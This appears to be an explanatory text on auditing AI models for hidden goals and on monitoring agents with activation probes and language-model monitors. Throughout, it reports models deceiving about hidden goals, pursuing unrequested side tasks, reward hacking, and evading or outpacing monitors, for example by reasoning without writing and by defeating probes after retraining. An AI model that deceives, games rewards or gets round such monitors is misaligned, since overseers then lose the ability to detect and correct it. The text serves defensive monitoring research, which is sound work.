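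Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. Her tool detects the goal in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the goal, and the tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900. If it flags her model, the chance that the model has the goal is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.60}{0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.05}=\frac{0.060}{0.105}\approx 57\%$$

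and if it doesn't, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90\times0.95}=\frac{0.040}{0.895}\approx 4.5\%$$

The positive result changes her estimate a great deal. The negative one only halves it, because the tool misses four goals in ten.

Suppose she also runs a behavioural test, which flags half the models that have the goal and 10% of those that don't. If the two methods err independently, the chance that a model has the goal is 87% after two positive results and 2.5% after two negative ones. But the test may miss the same goals as the tool. If it misses every goal that the tool misses, the chance after two negative results is about 5%, no lower than after a negative result from the tool alone.

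Investigators rarely know these rates. To measure how often a method detects a goal, they need models that certainly have that goal. In practice someone has to plant it, and the detection rate then depends heavily on how they planted it, as in AuditBench.

The false-positive rate is even harder to measure, because doing so requires models known to lack the goal, and nobody can certify that about a real model. Researchers can build harmless models for comparison, but they need many. The audit that identified three sabotaging models flagged neither of its two harmless ones, but a method with a 30% false-positive rate would also flag neither about half the time.

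Language models also do much of the grading in these studies. In their September assessment, Anthropic's researchers could not check every grader output, and they trusted differences between conditions more than any single rate. The 10% starting estimate is a guess too.

An investigator can still work with ranges. If her tool's detection rate is between 20% and 60%, and its false-positive rate is between 5% and 15%, then a positive finding raises her probability estimate from 10% to somewhere between 13% and 57%. Running the tool on more harmless models would narrow that range.

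## Using internal signals to monitor an agent at work

A runtime monitor often has to judge each of an agent's steps before the agent takes the next, whereas an auditor can spend days on one finding. Developers usually use a second language model as the monitor and have it read the agent's actions and written reasoning. A probe on the agent's activations takes far less compute to run, and developers need such probes more as written reasoning becomes less informative.

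### What a monitor can read

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether they intended it. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Each type of evidence takes resources to collect and use, and each misses some things.

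| Evidence | Cost | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as commands and their results | A language model has to read every step, often along with earlier ones | Harm that depends on why the agent acted, or on facts missing from the transcript |
| Written reasoning | The same, plus the reasoning itself, which can be long | Anything the agent works out without writing it down |
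| Activations | Very little computing per step, but developers need the model's weights and labelled runs | Misbehaviour that doesn't produce the pattern the probe learned |

If a coding agent deletes a folder of test results, someone reading only the command can't tell whether the agent was tidying up or hiding a failure. The agent's written reasoning may show which, if it includes the reason. A probe may give a high score if the activations resemble those from earlier cases of concealment.

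*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors did better when they could read the agent's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It also found that giving a weak monitor more computing time helped, and that the benefit grew faster when the monitor could read the reasoning. Losing access to written reasoning would therefore make monitoring less effective.

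### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Researchers from several AI companies and institutes described monitoring written reasoning as promising, imperfect and possibly fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still offered reassuring evidence. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

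*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's measurements of how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The results show that the newer model can do much more thinking without writing anything a monitor could read, but they don't test whether it would plan something harmful this way.

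Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that read only their actions, but the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

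OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models scale.

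Training may be able to reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative. That is encouraging, but developers would have to choose to add this stage, and UK AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute judges that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

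### From a signal to an alarm

Suppose a company wants an alarm when its coding agent does something the user didn't ask for. It first needs an internal signal that might distinguish such steps, such as a pattern that appears when the model makes a statement it represents as false. It then collects runs with and without the unwanted behaviour and labels every step. The harmless runs should include look-alikes, such as deleting temporary files on request, because otherwise a probe trained on these runs may learn to detect deletion. Steps from the same task share file names and other details, so they should all go into either the training set or the test set.

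The company trains a probe on these labels as described earlier, and the probe gives each new step a score. Next it has to combine the scores over an episode. If 49 steps score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the average is only 0.068, so an average would hide a single bad action. The maximum, 0.95, would reveal it. But the maximum also gives every harmless step a chance to raise an alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, the share of harmless 50-step episodes with at least one alarm is

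$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

Requiring two alarms cuts this to about 9% but misses harm that takes only one step. Because one odd file may affect many steps, real errors tend to cluster, so the company should measure the episode rate directly.

To set the threshold, the company runs the probe on harmless episodes left out of training and finds the score that only 1% of steps exceed. A step above that score goes to a check that uses more compute, typically a large language model that reads the transcript, and then perhaps to a person. The company also has to decide whether the agent waits during the review. Waiting makes more sense before a payment or a deletion than before reading a file.

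### Probes for falsehoods and sabotage

The most thorough public test of such probes on agents is *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set out to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They avoided the word "deception" because it usually implies intent. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that a stick insect is built to create false beliefs in anyone who looks at it, but has no strategy. Calling a model's behaviour strategic deception requires knowing what the model would have done in other circumstances.

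The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, the context alone shows whether a statement is false, for instance because it contradicts the result of a tool call. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing material with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. True and false cases are equally common, and Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the material is artificial, and only 5.5% of it contains written reasoning.

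They trained four kinds of probe, all reading the same six layers. For the open model Qwen3.5-397B, the simplest was a set of linear probes with 24,582 weights in total. The largest was a small transformer with 7.3 million weights, which compares activations across tokens and layers. Another, called EFC, has 3.2 million weights and uses the activations' averages over a stretch of text and how they vary together. All are tiny compared with the model's 397 billion parameters.

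To monitor an agent, the researchers paused it after every tool call and added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and took the difference between the probe's two scores:

$$s_t=f(\text{transcript up to step }t,\ \text{“No”})-f(\text{transcript up to step }t,\ \text{“Yes”})$$

If the agent has strayed from its task, "No" is the false answer and should score higher. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 would give a difference of 0.7. If something else in the transcript raises both scores, say to 0.60 and 0.55, the difference is only 0.05.

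The tests used two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena (700 episodes) and BashArena (3,140 episodes). In some episodes, the agent's instructions included a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. The tests counted every step from the first side-task action onwards as bad. They sensibly counted earlier steps in the same episodes as harmless, so a probe that merely detected the hidden instruction would raise false alarms on those steps.

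On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, a language model that reads only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, and on one of the three largest agents the probes didn't beat the text monitor on SHADE-Arena. The gap was wider when false positives were held to 1% of harmless steps, which matters more for deployment. At that limit, EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's bad steps than the open model Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

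The set-up limits what these results show. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the same harmless steps on which they reported results, so the 1% false-alarm rate was guaranteed on those steps and could be higher on new tasks. The text monitors weren't allowed to read the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat monitors that can read it. Some commercial models might have been stronger competitors, but their providers blocked many of the requests. The agents strayed because their instructions told them to, and an agent acting on a goal it learned in training might have different activations.

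The choice of probe mattered on some models. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, while the linear probes scored 0.89. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set. In November, FAR.AI followed this work with a synthetic dataset of agent scenarios that are more realistic than the original data and cover several domains.

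### A goal the probe detects only sometimes

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their approach on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it didn't have, which a reader can't tell apart from the transcript alone. On five of the eight, the AUROC for distinguishing them was between 0.904 and 0.997.

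A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the largest probe. An auditor who can see these probabilities should try this method first.

One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, with a false positive rate of 2%. When the instructions described a free-tier user, it caught only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free-tier users, the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was working correctly, but an auditor who used only free-tier conversations would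 have wrongly cleared the model. A monitor running during enterprise conversations would have had a much better chance of detecting the goal.

### Probes for reward hacking

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a reward without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks. Its examples include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem, so the rates cover more than breaking into a grader. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

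Its researchers started with simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted one average activation vector from another:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{hacking}}-\bar h_{\text{not hacking}}$$

To find out what the direction $d$ represents, the researchers looked for internet text that activates it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a network that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something general about gaming a measure.

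According to Goodfire, probes for this signal work well outside their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. The title's claim that models "know" is harder to support. The direction responds to text *about* cheating, so it might also be active when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it, or reads a warning against one. A developer would want to measure how often the probes raise false alarms in those cases.

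Goodfire got its direction by subtracting averages, and FAR.AI trained its probes on labelled examples. Neither method starts from a traced circuit, and nor do most deployed probes. They detect something that accompanied the behaviour in the training examples. It may help cause the behaviour, result from it, or be a feature of the situations where the behaviour tends to occur.

### Counting false alarms

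Suppose an agent takes a million steps and 100 of them are bad. A probe that detects 93% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 93 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, despite the probe's high accuracy.

Now suppose that a language model rereads each flagged step, confirming 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms.

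| Stage | Bad steps flagged | Harmless steps flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the check | about 84 | about 200 | 30% |

People can review 284 alarms. Combining the probe with the language model also takes little compute, because the language model reads only about 1% of the steps. If each check by the language model took 1,000 times as much compute as running the probe on a step, using both would take about a ninetieth of the compute needed for the language model to check every step.

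The 2% figure is too low if the check makes the same mistakes as the probe. An authorised security test, for example, may trigger both. If the check wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms instead, about 1,000 remain and only 8% of the final alarms are real. The check also can't recover the seven bad steps that the probe missed. Lowering the probe's threshold might raise its detection rate to 98% and its false-positive rate to 5%. After the check, that would catch four or five more bad steps, but the language model would have to read about 40,000 more harmless ones.

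Whether the probe is useful by itself depends on how common the behaviour is. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, which is Goodfire's lowest figure, the same 93% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, applied to whole runs, would make about 99% of alarms correct. A developer could then use the probe alone to find broken training tasks. For rare sabotage, a 1% false-positive rate is far too high without further checks. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, and at that rate about 4.8 million of them would be false alarms.

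### Monitors in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes, backed by a check that takes more compute, to detect jailbreaks, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Jailbreaks are probably easier to detect than sabotage by an agent, because testers can write as many jailbreaks as they need and the harmful request is usually somewhere in the text.

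Anthropic has also begun to monitor for misbehaviour that its models don't put into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason this is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is justified, because the text often includes invented details. A false detail matters less if it only prompts a closer look at the transcript.

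### When the task, the prompt or the model changes

A threshold that works on one kind of task may fail on another. In BashArena's long episodes, a general follow-up question led to false positives, so Hollinsworth and colleagues switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That wording fits the test closely, but a company monitoring a real agent doesn't know what form misbehaviour will take. It may have to ask a vaguer question and accept more false alarms, or ask several specific questions.

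A new prompt format can also weaken a probe, as happened with the web agent's list of actions. Developers often change formats and may not think of this as changing the monitor.

Updating the model is riskier still. bigsnarfdude (2026), in *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about another FAR.AI study, draws attention to a result in which the AUROC of deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training had included no penalty from a detector. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe now tended to score honest cases above deceptive ones. (Training a model against a monitor carries a further risk, that the monitor will become uninformative.)

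If the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones but represents the difference along another direction, retraining the probe should help. But the model may have stopped treating the statements as false, in which case the old labels no longer identify statements it makes knowing they are false. Developers can at least detect a change by retesting the probe on a fixed set of labelled runs after every update. They should do this before the new model starts work, because if the probe then raises no alarms, they can't tell from that alone whether the agent is behaving well or the probe is broken.

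### What a known circuit would add

The Sokoban player illustrates what a monitor built on a circuit could do. Suppose that boxes must never cross a certain square. The network's path channels indicate where it plans to push each box, sometimes dozens of steps ahead. A monitor could check the activations at and around that square and raise an alarm before the first push. Researchers would not need to collect examples of the violation, and they could predict some of the monitor's errors. For instance, two rival routes are often active early in planning, so the monitor should wait until one has suppressed the other.

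Developers of a language-model agent could use a circuit to decide where to attach the probe. If they knew how the web agent compares an intended button with the buttons on the page, they could read the result of that comparison, which should depend less on the format of the button list. After an update, they could repeat the interventions that established the circuit to check whether the same step still has the same function. If the monitor then raised no alarm, that would be better evidence that the agent was behaving well.

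But bad steps would still be rare even if the circuit were known, so a small error rate would still produce many false alarms. Knowing the circuit also wouldn't show whether an action was allowed, since the same circuit might delete a file whether or not the user had asked for it. The agent might also act through different components, as GPT-2 did when backup heads took over the name task. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, a monitor attached to the look-ahead would have predicted a move that the network didn't play.

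Tracing a full circuit for every monitor would be too slow for most developers, particularly if they had to repeat the work for each new model. They could more quickly test whether the signal affects the behaviour by suppressing the probe's direction in a sample of runs and checking whether the agent misbehaves less often than when they suppress random directions of the same size. If it does, the signal probably contributes to the behaviour. Otherwise, the probe may still be useful, but developers should retest it more often and rely on it less in unfamiliar tasks.
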